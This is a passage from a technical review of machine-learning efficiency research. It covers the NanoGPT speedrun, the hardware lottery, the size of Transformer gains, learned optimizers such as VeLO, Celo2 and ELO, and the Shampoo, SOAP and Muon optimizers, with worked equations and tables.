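| 6 November 2024 | 8.2 | Extra skip connections, a cap on output scores |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.03 | Longer sequences with a faster attention program |
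| 26 January 2025 | 2.93 | Smaller batches |

The table leaves out 14 records. All 20 improvements together made training about 15 times faster. The five largest steps account for a factor of five, and the other 15 for a factor of three. Half of the records cut the previous time by less than 8%. Some, such as a software upgrade that saved 1.1 minutes, had nothing to do with the design of the network.

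*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* separates the two kinds of change for a later period. By its rough estimates, changes to the model and its training saved a total of 19 seconds, and engineering saved 9. Wang (2026) reported on X in June that an effort to automate AI research had cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, but this claim still needs confirmation.

Much of the progress came from reusing published work. Contestants took the cap on output scores from Google's Gemma 2, and their use of squared ReLU traces back to Primer. Every record also comes with code, so the contest's history is unusually complete. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) used that history to create 19 tasks in which AI agents try to reproduce the next improvement. Prime Intellect, a company that ran agents on the speedrun, found that they combined methods well but depended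 on new human records for further progress.

The speedrun is itself a proxy task, and Jordan concedes that some of its tricks probably won't work on large models. The version of 18 October 2024 was about 3.5 times faster than the baseline. When it was scaled up to 1.5 billion weights, it matched GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on one benchmark at 2.5 times lower cost than Karpathy's version. The advantage seems to have shrunk with size, although the two figures measure different things.

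### A moving target

Human designs improve while a search runs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with openly published recipes from 2019 to 2025. They estimate that better architectures and training methods, leaving data aside, reduced the computation needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 1.24 each year. At that rate, an architecture found by search that reduces computation by a factor of 1.5 loses its lead in under two years unless its users can add the same human improvements to it.

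Primer fits this account, since much of its speedup disappeared when it was compared with a Transformer that included known improvements. The Evolved Transformer fits less well, because its larger versions fell behind even a Transformer without special improvements. A single component is less likely to become outdated, since people can add it to the latest design, which may be one reason components did better than whole architectures.

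### The hardware lottery and software lock-in

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Researchers had most of the methods needed for deep networks decades before they had suitable chips. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

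GPUs happen to be very good at multiplying matrices, and later chips specialized in it further. Transformers consist largely of these multiplications. Capsule networks, a human design meant to better recognize rotated objects, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that hardware built for Transformers could hold back text diffusion, a different way of generating language.

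Software has a similar effect. DeepSeek's mix of attention types broke the assumptions of PagedAttention, a standard method for managing the cache, so the company built its own cache layout. It also wrote custom GPU programs to replace most of the hundreds of small operations in its design. A researcher with a promising searched network can rarely do this much engineering, and without it the network may look slow. Hardware constraints affect even established components such as SwiGLU, which DeepSeek proposes replacing with a function that needs no exponentials or divisions.

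This explanation accounts for the failure of unusual designs, whether a person or a program produced them. It does less to explain why searches failed to find better designs among those that GPUs handle well. Hooker also admits that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware. Lock-in has limits too, since DeepSeek and NVIDIA both invested in new software when the savings were large enough.

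### How much there was left to find

Another possibility is that the Transformer left little room for improvement. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small models with and without later changes and measuring how much computation each needed to reach the same loss. Most changes reduced this by less than a factor of 2. The gains also overlapped. The separate gains on the way from an LSTM to a modern Transformer multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the measured total was 7.9.

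They then trained three kinds of network at several sizes: LSTMs, modern Transformers, and Transformers without four of the changes made since 2017. As computation increased, loss fell at nearly the same rate for both kinds of Transformer, so those changes gave about the same multiplier at every scale. The gap between LSTMs and Transformers grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at an easy loss target to 29-fold at a harder one.

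Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023, they estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold over LSTMs:

$$352 \times 3.7 \times 2.6 \approx 3{,}400$$

The first factor comes from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, and the second from a better split of computation between model size and training data. The last covers all the changes whose benefit does not depend on scale. On a logarithmic scale, the first two make up 88% of the total.

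If this is right, a search over variants of the Transformer could find only small gains. A much larger gain would require a design whose loss falls faster with computation, as the Transformer's did, and that advantage might hardly show in small trials. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing until there is enough computation to use them, so a search on small models could not detect the improvement.

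However, the extrapolation is long, since the largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million weights. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. Their experiments include no innovations after 2023 and measure only training computation, which leaves out most of the benefit of grouped-query or compressed attention.

Patel and Han also find modest gains, using a different method. They found that from 2019 to 2025, model recipes improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7, while better data improved it by a factor of 12. They caution that many model changes were valuable mainly because they made larger training runs possible, a benefit that small experiments cannot show. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise suggests that data quality and a few scale-dependent changes may explain most measured progress.

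The experiments cover only changes that people thought of, so they don't show how much better an architecture could be. Small gains since 2017 could mean that the Transformer is close to the best possible design, or that people and programs have both searched too close to the Transformer to find a better one.

### Benchmarks and fashion in the community's search

The distributed-search argument assumes that the community selects good designs, but the community has some of the same faults as automated search. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that AI researchers optimize the same metrics they use to judge progress. For example, all speedrun contestants optimize for the same validation text. The 1% rule limits lucky passes in a single test, but people can make hundreds of attempts, so some may still pass by luck. Published changes to the Transformer also did poorly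 when Zhao and colleagues retested them.

Full-size training runs offer some protection against bad designs, because a company that pays for one wants the design to work. But these runs rarely include a controlled comparison. DeepSeek credits the improvement of its V4 base models to architecture, data and training methods together, without a second full-size model to separate their effects. It also kept every detail of its previous model that it did not mention changing. Other developers may copy a useless part of a successful model along with the rest, and the part's popularity then looks like evidence that it works.

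## Learned optimizers, 2016–2026

The searches behind PowerSign and Lion produced optimizers written as formulas. A learned optimizer is instead a small neural network, and training it is called meta-training. The crossover argument applies directly to learned optimizers, because they should improve with more computation for meta-training.

### The meta-training objective

Meta-training has two levels. An inner run trains an ordinary network with weights $\theta$, and an outer run adjusts the weights $\phi$ of the optimizer. Andrychowicz and colleagues wrote the problem in essentially this form:

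$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_f\big[\,w_1 f(\theta_1) + w_2 f(\theta_2) + \dots + w_T f(\theta_T)\,\big]$$

The optimizer produces each set of weights from the one before:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + g_\phi\big(\nabla f(\theta_{t-1}),\, h_{t-1}\big)$$

Here $f$ is the loss of a task drawn at random from a collection, $\mathbb{E}_f$ is the average over such tasks, and $T$ is the length of the inner run. The optimizer $g_\phi$ receives the gradient and its own memory $h_{t-1}$ of earlier steps, and outputs the change to the weights. The number $w_t$ sets how much the loss at step $t$ counts.

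Andrychowicz and colleagues trained their optimizer to minimize a weighted sum of the losses at each step $t$, with every weight $w_t$ set to 1. Users mostly care about the final loss, which would mean setting $w_T$ to 1 and the others to 0. But the training processed each run in short segments, and with those weights only the last segment would have provided a training signal.

Their optimizer was an LSTM with two layers of 20 units. It updated each weight of the inner network separately, using the same $\phi$ for all weights but a separate memory for each, so one small optimizer could train networks of any size. The outer run used Adam.

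*Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (2016) used an LSTM, a type of recurrent neural network, as an optimizer. For one experiment, the LSTM was meta-trained on 100-step runs in which a network with one hidden layer of 20 units learned to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. It clearly beat Adam and three other standard optimizers with tuned learning rates. It was still ahead when the run continued to 200 steps, and when the inner network had twice as many units or a second hidden layer. But it no longer worked well when the inner network's activation function was changed from a sigmoid to ReLU. *Learning Gradient Descent* (2017) reports that the loss also rose dramatically when this kind of optimizer ran for much more than 200 steps.

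Failures like these concern meta-generalization, or how well a learned optimizer works on tasks, network sizes and run lengths that its meta-training did not cover. Human-designed optimizers also have to generalize, but people can retune them for each new task.

### Meta-gradients over long runs

The obvious remedy for short runs is to meta-train on long ones, but the gradient with respect to $\phi$, the meta-gradient, then becomes unreliable. The optimizer's weights affect every step, and each step affects all later ones. For the loss at the end of a run, the chain rule gives

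$$\frac{d f(\theta_T)}{d\phi} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_T} \sum_{k=1}^{T} \left(\prod_{i=k+1}^{T} \frac{\partial \theta_i}{\partial \theta_{i-1}}\right) \frac{\partial \theta_k}{\partial \phi}$$

The last factor is the direct effect of $\phi$ on step $k$, and the product carries that effect forward to the end of the run. With a single weight and plain gradient descent, each factor in the product is $1 - \alpha h$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $h$ the curvature of the loss. The factor's magnitude exceeds 1 where the loss curves downwards, or where it curves upwards so steeply that each step overshoots further than the last. If every factor is 1.01, the effect of a change at the first step grows about 21,000-fold over 1,000 steps and about $10^{43}$-fold over 10,000. If every factor is 0.99, the effect shrinks to 0.00004 of its original size after 1,000 steps, and the early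 steps provide almost no signal.

Andrychowicz and colleagues limited the problem by tracing effects back through only 20 steps at a time. This keeps the product short but biases the result, because a step that helps at first but does harm 50 steps later looks good.

Evolution strategies avoid the product altogether. The program adds random noise $\epsilon_i$ to the optimizer's weights, trains a network with the altered optimizer, trains another with the noise subtracted, and compares the results:

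$$\nabla_\phi J \approx \frac{1}{2\sigma^2 P} \sum_{i=1}^{P} \epsilon_i \big[J(\phi + \epsilon_i) - J(\phi - \epsilon_i)\big]$$

$J$ is the score of a run, $\sigma$ the size of the noise and $P$ the number of pairs. Suppose that $\phi$ is a single number, $\sigma$ is 0.1 and one pair uses $\epsilon = 0.1$. If the run with $\phi + 0.1$ ends with a loss of 2.3 and the run with $\phi - 0.1$ ends with 2.1, the estimated slope is $0.1 \times 0.2 / 0.02 = 1$, so lowering $\phi$ should reduce the loss. The estimate needs only the scores, and averaging over the noise smooths out the extreme sensitivity of long runs. *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) reports that meta-training is often extremely unstable without this smoothing.

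The drawback is cost, since each estimate requires complete training runs. Paul Vicol, Luke Metz and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein reduced it in 2021 with persistent evolution strategies. Their method divides a run into short segments and updates $\phi$ after each one, while the inner networks continue from where they stopped. The network in segment $k$ reflects the noise from all earlier segments as well as the current one, so the method multiplies the difference in loss by the sum of all that noise:

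$$\hat g_k = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2 P} \sum_{i=1}^{P} \xi_k^{(i)} \big[L_k^{+} - L_k^{-}\big]^{(i)}, \qquad \xi_k^{(i)} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \epsilon_j^{(i)}$$

$L_k^+$ and $L_k^-$ are the losses of the two networks in a pair, summed over the segment. Using the accumulated noise removes the bias of ordinary truncation. With segments of 50 steps, a run of 2,000 steps gives 40 updates instead of one. The estimates get noisier late in a run because the accumulated sum keeps growing.

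### VeLO

Metz and colleagues at Google trained their optimizer, VeLO, using ordinary evolution strategies with complete runs, which took a very large amount of computation. For each tensor (an array of weights, such as one layer's matrix), an LSTM with 512 units takes as input summary statistics of the weights and gradients, the training loss, and the fraction of the run completed. It outputs the weights of a tiny network with two hidden layers of four units, which computes the change to each weight in the tensor. A model has far fewer tensors than weights, so the LSTM adds little computation to each step. The LSTMs for different tensors also exchange a shared signal.

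Metz and colleagues meta-trained on tasks that included image classifiers, small Transformers, recurrent networks and other learned optimizers. They chose sizes and settings at random and varied the tasks further, for example by rescaling weights or changing numerical precision. They scored each run by its final training loss. Meta-training took about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 TPU chips and used roughly 4,000 TPU-months, about 40 times the chip time of the searches for Lion. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, put the computation at about ten times that used for GPT-3.

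The main test of VeLO used 83 small tasks, each taking under an hour on one chip. VeLO had no settings to tune, yet it trained faster on every task than Adam did with a learning rate chosen from 15 options. To match the loss VeLO reached in 10,000 steps, Adam needed more than four times as many steps on about half of the tasks and over 16 times as many on more than 14% of them.

Tuning only Adam's learning rate makes a fairly weak baseline, because VeLO changes its step sizes during the run. Metz and colleagues also compared VeLO with a stronger baseline, NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW. For each task, they tried 1,000 combinations of NAdamW's learning rate, schedule, weight decay and other settings. A single VeLO run beat the best of them on more than 85% of the tasks. VeLO also matched or beat the best of 20 Adam runs on five of six larger workloads from MLCommons, an industry group that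 publishes benchmarks.

VeLO learned to increase its step size quickly at the start of a run and shrink it towards the end, much like the schedules people use, though nobody programmed it to. It also varied its step size between tensors of the same network by factors of up to a million, which none of the hand-designed optimizers in the comparison did.

As with architecture searches, VeLO's meta-training is worthwhile only if later runs save more compute than it used, which at this performance would require very wide use. If a VeLO run of one chip-hour replaces an Adam run of four, it saves three chip-hours, so recovering the 2.9 million chip-hours of meta-training would take about a million runs. Avoiding the tuning runs would lower that number. A few very large training runs could recover the compute much sooner, but VeLO works poorly on those.

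### VeLO's limits and an independent retest

Metz and colleagues reported that VeLO fell behind tuned optimizers on models with more than about 500 million weights. Few of its meta-training tasks had used models with even 5% as many weights. On image Transformers trained with a huge photo collection, VeLO kept up with an Adam setup tuned for over a year, except on the larger models. In the only run on a language model with 8 billion weights, VeLO was unstable and did worse at each step than an untuned Adafactor, even though VeLO processed four times as many examples per step.

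Even at 100 million weights, many of VeLO's language-model runs diverged until the team added a small weight decay by hand. On small Transformers, VeLO could handle batches about ten times larger than Adam could, but this advantage shrank as models grew and was no longer clear at 100 million weights.

Run length was a second limit. VeLO's meta-training covered runs of at most 200,000 steps. On a model that predicts crystal energies, 46,000 steps with VeLO beat 184,000 steps with tuned Adam, but VeLO runs of 200,000 steps or more ended with a higher loss than shorter VeLO runs.

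VeLO also had trouble continuing from a partly trained model, because every run in its meta-training had started from random weights. When Metz and colleagues switched to VeLO partway through a run with another optimizer, the loss jumped immediately. This is a serious drawback for language models, which developers usually train further after pretraining.

In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) retested VeLO on four MLCommons workloads against five hand-designed optimizers with default settings. The table gives training losses after a fixed number of steps.

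| Workload | Best hand-designed optimizer | VeLO | VeLO's place among six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteo (advertisement clicks) | 0.1220 | 0.1229 | 3rd |
| FastMRI (medical scans) | 0.2692 | 0.2804 | 4th |
| ImageNet | 0.0470 | 0.1046 | 4th |
| OGBG (molecules) | 0.0165 | 0.0153 | 1st |

VeLO won on OGBG, the one workload where it had lost to Adam in Google's own tests. The difference in tuning may explain the reversal, since Google's team had tuned Adam for each workload. VeLO also had the lowest validation loss on ImageNet despite its high training loss.

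Rezk and colleagues then measured speed against targets set at the best optimizer's typical result after 75% of the time allowed. VeLO missed the training-loss targets on FastMRI and ImageNet, and the researchers concluded that it was not faster than its competitors.

They also disputed the claim that VeLO needs no tuning. A user must tell VeLO in advance how many steps the run will take, and this number affected the outcome. When they entered 75% of the steps that would fit in the time limit, VeLO reached the training target on Criteo but missed it on OGBG. When they entered 100%, the results were reversed. AdamW needs the same information when used with a common schedule, so VeLO is no harder to use in this respect.

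The retest does not show that VeLO is a bad optimizer, because Rezk and colleagues compared it with the best of five other optimizers on each workload, and nobody knows beforehand which will be best. But the hand-designed optimizers weren't tuned on these workloads either, so the results contradict a general speedup of four times or more. They fit a simpler account in which VeLO does very well on tasks like those in its meta-training and about as well as the other optimizers elsewhere.

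### Smaller optimizers and Celo2

Later teams stopped trying to cover every task with more computation. μLO (2024) combined a small learned optimizer with μP, a set of human-derived rules for adjusting a network's initial weights and step sizes to its width. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the design changes that improved generalization. Celo (2025) reduced meta-training to 24 GPU-hours, but performed somewhat worse than VeLO and did not generalize to large tasks. Google had released VeLO for its own framework, JAX, which was a practical obstacle to adoption. PyLO (2025), a software library, runs learned optimizers in the more widely used PyTorch.

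Celo2, from February 2026, needed only 4.5 GPU-hours of meta-training. Moudgil and colleagues used four image-classification tasks with pictures shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, runs of 100 to 2,000 steps, and persistent evolution strategies. The learned part is a network with two hidden layers of eight units. For each weight, it receives the gradient, the current value and several running averages like those in Adam, and outputs a proposed change. For a weight matrix $W$, the full update is

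$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta_t \left(\frac{O_t}{\text{RMS}(O_t)} + \lambda W_t\right), \qquad O_t = \text{orthogonalize}(\Delta_t)$$

where $\Delta_t$ holds the network's proposals, $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay. Orthogonalization, taken from Muon, makes an update act about equally strongly in all of a matrix's main directions. RMS is the root mean square of the entries.

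Dividing by the RMS makes the typical entry change by about $\eta_t$, whatever the size of the network's output. Proposals of 3 and 4 for two weights become 0.85 and 1.13, and so do proposals of 300 and 400. A network meta-trained on tiny classifiers may output numbers that are much too large or too small for a language model, and the division corrects this. People then choose the step size themselves.

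Moudgil and colleagues tested the parts of the recipe on a language model with 30 million weights, using a version without orthogonalization:

| Version | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Full recipe | 3.812 |
| No output normalization | 3.961 |
| Output normalization added only after meta-training | 3.992 |
| Network also outputs a separate size for each update | 3.900 |
| Four hidden units per layer instead of eight | 4.128 |
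| No task augmentation | 4.417 |

Task augmentation made the largest difference. It multiplies the inner network's weights by a random factor between 0.001 and 1,000, so meta-training exposes the optimizer to gradients of very different sizes. Output normalization helped only if it was used during meta-training, which suggests the optimizer learns a different rule when it cannot control the size of its steps.

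Celo2's hand-tuned step size also mattered. Its best learning rate was 0.000464 on the model with 30 million weights and 0.00002 on one with 1.3 billion, 23 times lower. An optimizer that sets its own step size would have to predict this change from training on tiny image classifiers. Celo learned its schedule along with its update rule, and Moudgil and colleagues blame this for its failure on large tasks.

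With these changes, Celo2 trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights stably and reached a lower loss than both AdamW and VeLO. On an image Transformer, in a run 25 times longer than any in its meta-training, it reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. It also matched AdamW on three Atari games, where VeLO stopped improving early.

The figure of 4.5 GPU-hours covers only the final meta-training run, not the experiments that led to the recipe. People chose the recipe partly by its results on a language model, so language modeling influenced Celo2's design even though its weights were trained only on image tasks.

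### ELO and the comparison with Muon

Later in 2026, Huang and colleagues kept Celo2's structure and changed its meta-training. Their method, ELO, makes two changes.

The first is to spend less time on the beginnings of runs. Normal meta-training starts each inner run from random weights, so it trains the optimizer repeatedly on the early steps and rarely on the late ones. ELO saves the state at which a run's loss was lowest, just before it levelled off or diverged, and starts the next run from that state with probability 0.8. In one comparison, raising this probability from 0.1 to 0.9 extended the longest chain of runs from about 5,000 steps to 91,000.

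An untrained optimizer makes large errors on such long runs, so ELO also uses a teacher. At first the learned optimizer only imitates a human-designed one, and its own results gradually take over:

$$L_{\text{meta}} = (1-a)\, L_{\text{imitation}} + a\, L_{\text{task}}$$

Here $a$ rises from 0 to 1 during meta-training. The imitation loss compares the direction and size of the two optimizers' updates, weighted 0.7 and 0.3. The inner network's weights are a blend of both optimizers' steps, in proportions also set by $a$. The best teacher was Muon for Celo2's structure and Adam for an older learned optimizer that treats each weight separately.

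Meta-training Celo2 in this way took 6 hours and 25 minutes on one H100 GPU, compared with 5 hours and 11 minutes for the original recipe. The resulting optimizer, ELO-Celo2, beat AdamW in every test. On ImageNet, it raised an image Transformer's accuracy from 74.0% to 76.4% and ResNet-50's from 75.8% to 76.1%. The image tests did not include Muon.

ELO-Celo2 reached a lower validation loss than Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights, but Muon did better on a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained on about 10 billion tokens. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers carry over to larger models less well than strong hand-designed ones do. The Evolved Transformer had also lost its lead as models grew.

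Three sizes are too few to establish a trend. The team trained the largest model on only about eight tokens per weight, compared with about 20 for the smaller ones, and tuned weight decay only on the 124-million-weight model. Either difference might have favoured Muon, and the experiments do not separate their effects from that of size.

### Runtime and memory

Comparisons by number of steps favour learned optimizers if each of their steps takes longer. In October 2026, Choi, Maulana and Jung measured this for their own optimizer in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*. The optimizer stores averages of the gradient over different past periods, and a small network sets how much of each to use. Its steps took 1.135 times as long as Adam's on a tiny version of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, and 2.336 times as long on a tiny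 GPT. The number of arithmetic operations rose by only 3.5% and 16.6%, so counting operations would have missed most of the extra time.

Choi and colleagues compared the learned optimizer with Adam at its default settings. The learned optimizer reduced validation loss by 9.1% on the tiny BERT and by 0.4% on the tiny GPT, but tuning Adam could shrink both gains. Each step took 2.336 times as long as with Adam, so the learned optimizer saves time only if it needs at least 57% fewer steps. It stored 466 megabytes of data for the tiny GPT, while Adam stored 55.

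Celo2 takes less compute to run. Moudgil and colleagues found that its version without orthogonalization took the same time as Adam, so the learned network itself added almost no time. The full version took about 1.3 times as long because of the orthogonalization, which it shares with Muon. Memory is a bigger problem, since Celo2 needs about five numbers per weight, including the weight itself, while Adam needs three. At 32-bit precision, a model with 1.3 billion weights would need about 26 gigabytes with Celo2 and 16 with Adam.

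An optimizer's work per step depends on the number of weights, while the rest of the step also grows with the number of examples in the batch. Larger batches should therefore reduce the relative slowdown from a learned optimizer, but they don't remove its extra memory use.

### How much of the performance comes from learning

On one reading, learned optimizers are catching up. Between 2022 and 2026, meta-training fell from 4,000 TPU-months to a few GPU-hours, and the learned optimizers went from failing above 500 million weights to beating AdamW at 1.3 billion. On the other reading, they improved because people took decisions away from the learned part and gave them back to human-designed rules:

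| Decision | VeLO | Celo2 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the update | Learned | Learned, then orthogonalized as in Muon |
| Size of the update | Learned | Normalized, with a hand-tuned learning rate |
| Change in step size over the run | Learned | Human-designed schedule |
| Updates for biases and word embeddings | Learned | AdamW |
| Weight decay | None by default | Hand-tuned |

An experiment in the appendix of *Celo2* comes close to isolating what the learned part adds. Moudgil and colleagues trained a language model of 124 million weights with Muon and with a version of Celo2 that differed only in what it orthogonalizes. Muon orthogonalizes a running average of the gradient, while Celo2 orthogonalizes the output of its learned network. The final validation losses were 3.35636 for Muon and 3.35588 for Celo2. This difference of 0.0005 is a tenth of the variation between repeated runs that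 Narang and colleagues measured on a different Transformer, so the learned network made no detectable difference to the final loss, although Celo2 was ahead for most of the run. The standard version of Celo2, which lacks a scaling factor that the matched version borrowed from a variant of Muon, finished slightly behind at 3.36785.

ELO's results support the learning side more strongly, because on two language models its optimizer beat the teacher it had imitated. ELO's older, simpler optimizer has neither orthogonalization nor output normalization, yet ELO raised its accuracy on the image Transformer from 32.1% to 75.2%, above AdamW's 74.0%. A learned rule can therefore do well without Muon's structure. However, this meta-training included imitating Adam, and human design can enter through a teacher as well as a formula.

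The version of Celo2 that uses its learned rule for all weights, without orthogonalization or AdamW, also trained the 124-million-weight model stably. Adding these two human-designed parts lowered the loss, and including them in meta-training lowered it further, apparently because the learned rule had adapted to them.

The evidence suggests that Celo2's performance on large models comes mainly from its human-designed structure, with learning adding a small gain that has not yet persisted at 1.3 billion weights. This is partly because the learned part has had so little training. Nobody has reported meta-training Celo2 or ELO on language models or with a budget close to VeLO's, and Huang and colleagues consider larger-scale meta-training crucial for broader generalization. A useful control would be a hand-written rule that combines the same running averages as Celo2's network. If that rule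 did equally well after similar tuning, the gain over Muon would come from the extra inputs.

Doubt about whether learned optimizers transfer to much larger models is a better explanation than compute for why practitioners keep using hand-designed ones. The largest model in the Celo2 and ELO tests had 1.3 billion weights, whereas DeepSeek used Muon, a hand-designed optimizer, for most of a model with 1.6 trillion. Compute no longer explains the preference, since anyone with one GPU can repeat the meta-training in an afternoon.

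## Shampoo, SOAP and Muon, 2018–2026

Shampoo, SOAP and Muon are human-designed optimizers that treat a layer's weights as a matrix instead of a list of separate numbers. Vineet Gupta, Tomer Koren and Yoram Singer published Shampoo, the first well-known optimizer of this kind, in 2018. SOAP and Muon followed in 2024. All three precondition the gradient, meaning they transform it before taking a step.

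### Preconditioning

Gradient descent is slow when the loss is much steeper in one direction than in another. Take the loss $f(x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}(100x^2 + y^2)$. Any learning rate above 0.02 makes $x$ overshoot further at each step. At 0.01, $x$ reaches its best value in one step, but $y$ shrinks by only 1% per step and needs 69 steps to halve. If the optimizer first divided the $x$ part of the gradient by 100, a learning rate of 1 would solve both in a single step. A preconditioner is a matrix $P$ that does this kind of rescaling:

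$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha P g_t$$

AdamW rescales each weight separately, so its $P$ has nonzero entries only on the diagonal. This fails when the steep direction involves several weights. Suppose the loss depends strongly on $x + y$ and weakly on $x - y$. Both weights then have gradients of similar size, and AdamW scales them by about the same amount, which leaves the imbalance between the two directions in place. A full matrix $P$ could correct it, but a 4,096 × 4,096 layer has 16.8 million weights, so $P$ would need about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ entries.

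### Shampoo's row and column statistics

Shampoo replaces the full matrix with two small ones. With $G_t$ for the gradient of a layer's weight matrix, the version that Khona and colleagues describe keeps the running averages

$$L_t = \beta L_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, G_t G_t^\top, \qquad R_t = \beta R_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, G_t^\top G_t$$

and changes the weights in proportion to

$$L_t^{-1/4}\, G_t\, R_t^{-1/4}$$

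Each entry of $L_t$ measures how strongly the gradients of two rows vary together, and $R_t$ does the same for columns. For the layer above, the two matrices hold 33.6 million numbers. The exponents make the size of the gradient cancel out of the update, as it does in Adam. If every gradient doubled, $L_t$ and $R_t$ would both grow fourfold and each inverse fourth root would shrink by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. Together the two roots would offset the doubling, so the update would stay the same.

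### SOAP as Adam in a rotated basis

SOAP, by Nikhil Vyas and colleagues, uses the same two averages to choose a better set of coordinates for Adam. Let the columns of $Q_L$ and $Q_R$ be the eigenvectors of $L_t$ and $R_t$, which are the directions along which the row and column statistics are uncorrelated. The update is

$$Q_L\, \text{Adam}\big(Q_L^\top G_t\, Q_R\big)\, Q_R^\top$$

The optimizer rotates the gradient into these coordinates, runs Adam there, and rotates the result back. In the example with $x + y$ and $x - y$, the rotation would turn the two combinations into separate coordinates, which Adam can scale independently. If the rows and columns were uncorrelated, SOAP would need no rotation and would be the same as Adam.

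The extra matrices take memory. For a square layer, SOAP stores six numbers per weight: Adam's two averages, the two statistics and their two sets of eigenvectors. AdamW stores two, and Muon stores one.

### Muon and the Newton-Schulz iteration

Muon keeps no statistics beyond a running average of the gradient:

$$M_t = \beta M_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, G_t$$

Any matrix can be written as $M = U \Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ each have perpendicular columns of length 1 and $\Sigma$ is diagonal. The diagonal entries of $\Sigma$, called singular values, measure how much the matrix stretches each direction. Gradients often have a few large singular values and many small ones. Muon sets all the singular values to 1 and steps along $U V^\top$, which is called orthogonalization.

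Computing $U$ and $V$ exactly at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates the result by repeated matrix multiplication. It divides $M_t$ by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which puts every singular value between 0 and 1, and then repeats

$$X \leftarrow aX + b\,(XX^\top)X + c\,(XX^\top)^2 X$$

As Amsel, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dion3*, this step leaves $U$ and $V$ unchanged and turns each singular value $x$ into $ax + bx^3 + cx^5$. Muon's developers chose the coefficients so that a few repetitions bring singular values across the range close to 1.

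Suppose that the averaged gradient is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2.4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

The square root of the sum of its squared entries is 2.5, so the starting values are 0.96 and 0.28. With $a = 2$, $b = -1.5$ and $c = 0.5$, they change as follows:

| Iteration | Larger singular value | Smaller singular value |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.960 | 0.280 |
| 1 | 1.001 | 0.528 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.856 |
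| 3 | 1.000 | 1.001 |

Gradient descent would move the first direction 3.4 times as far as the second. Muon moves both equally.

These coefficients only double a very small singular value at each iteration, so a value of 0.001 needs about ten iterations to get near 1. With coefficients of 3.4445, −4.7750 and 2.0315, it needs about six, but the values do not settle at 1, and even a value of exactly 1 would fall to 0.70. For its V4 models, DeepSeek used the faster set for eight iterations and then the slower set for two to settle the values.

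Adam without averaging would also treat the two directions equally in this example, because it keeps only the sign of each entry. The difference appears when the strong direction runs across several weights. Turning the same matrix by 45 degrees gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.55 & 0.85 \\ 0.85 & 1.55 \end{pmatrix}$$

which still has singular values of 2.4 and 0.7. All four entries are positive, so Adam's update consists of four ones. The singular values of that update are 2 and 0, and the weaker direction gets no update at all. Muon gives both directions a value of 1, as before.

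### Shampoo without averaging

Khona and colleagues show that Shampoo gives the same update as Muon if neither averages over past steps. In that case $L = GG^\top = U\Sigma^2 U^\top$ and $R = G^\top G = V\Sigma^2 V^\top$, so

$$L^{-1/4}\, G\, R^{-1/4} = \big(U\Sigma^{-1/2}U^\top\big)\big(U\Sigma V^\top\big)\big(V\Sigma^{-1/2}V^\top\big) = UV^\top$$

For the diagonal matrix above, each factor divides the first entry by $\sqrt{2.4}$ and the second by $\sqrt{0.7}$, so the two factors together leave 1 and 1. SOAP without averaging also reduces to $UV^\top$, since Adam then keeps only the signs of the singular values. The three optimizers therefore differ in practice because of what they average. Shampoo and SOAP track which directions have had large gradients over many steps, whereas Muon equalizes only the singular values of the current average gradient.

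### The cost of a step

Amsel and colleagues found that a Muon step took 26 times as long as an AdamW step on a language model with 7 billion weights, excluding the gradient calculation. They reduced this to four times as long, partly by orthogonalizing only some of each matrix's rows at each step.

Muon's orthogonalization adds proportionally less computation as the batch grows. By one count, five Newton-Schulz iterations on a square matrix with $n$ rows take $30n^3$ operations. Calculating the gradient for a batch of $B$ tokens takes about $6n^2B$, so the ratio is $5n/B$. With $n = 4{,}096$ and a million tokens per batch, orthogonalization adds about 2%. But if 100 GPUs share the batch and each repeats the orthogonalization, as in early implementations, it adds about 200%. A mixture of experts also raises the ratio, because each expert processes only part of the batch.

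### First results, 2024–2025

AlgoPerf, a benchmark from MLCommons, measures how long an optimizer takes to reach fixed targets on a varied set of tasks. In its 2024 competition, a version of Shampoo won the category that allowed tuning on each task. Schedule-free training, a form of AdamW without a preset learning-rate schedule, won the other category. The competition was good evidence for Shampoo because all entrants used the same hardware and rules, but its tasks were far smaller than training a leading language model.

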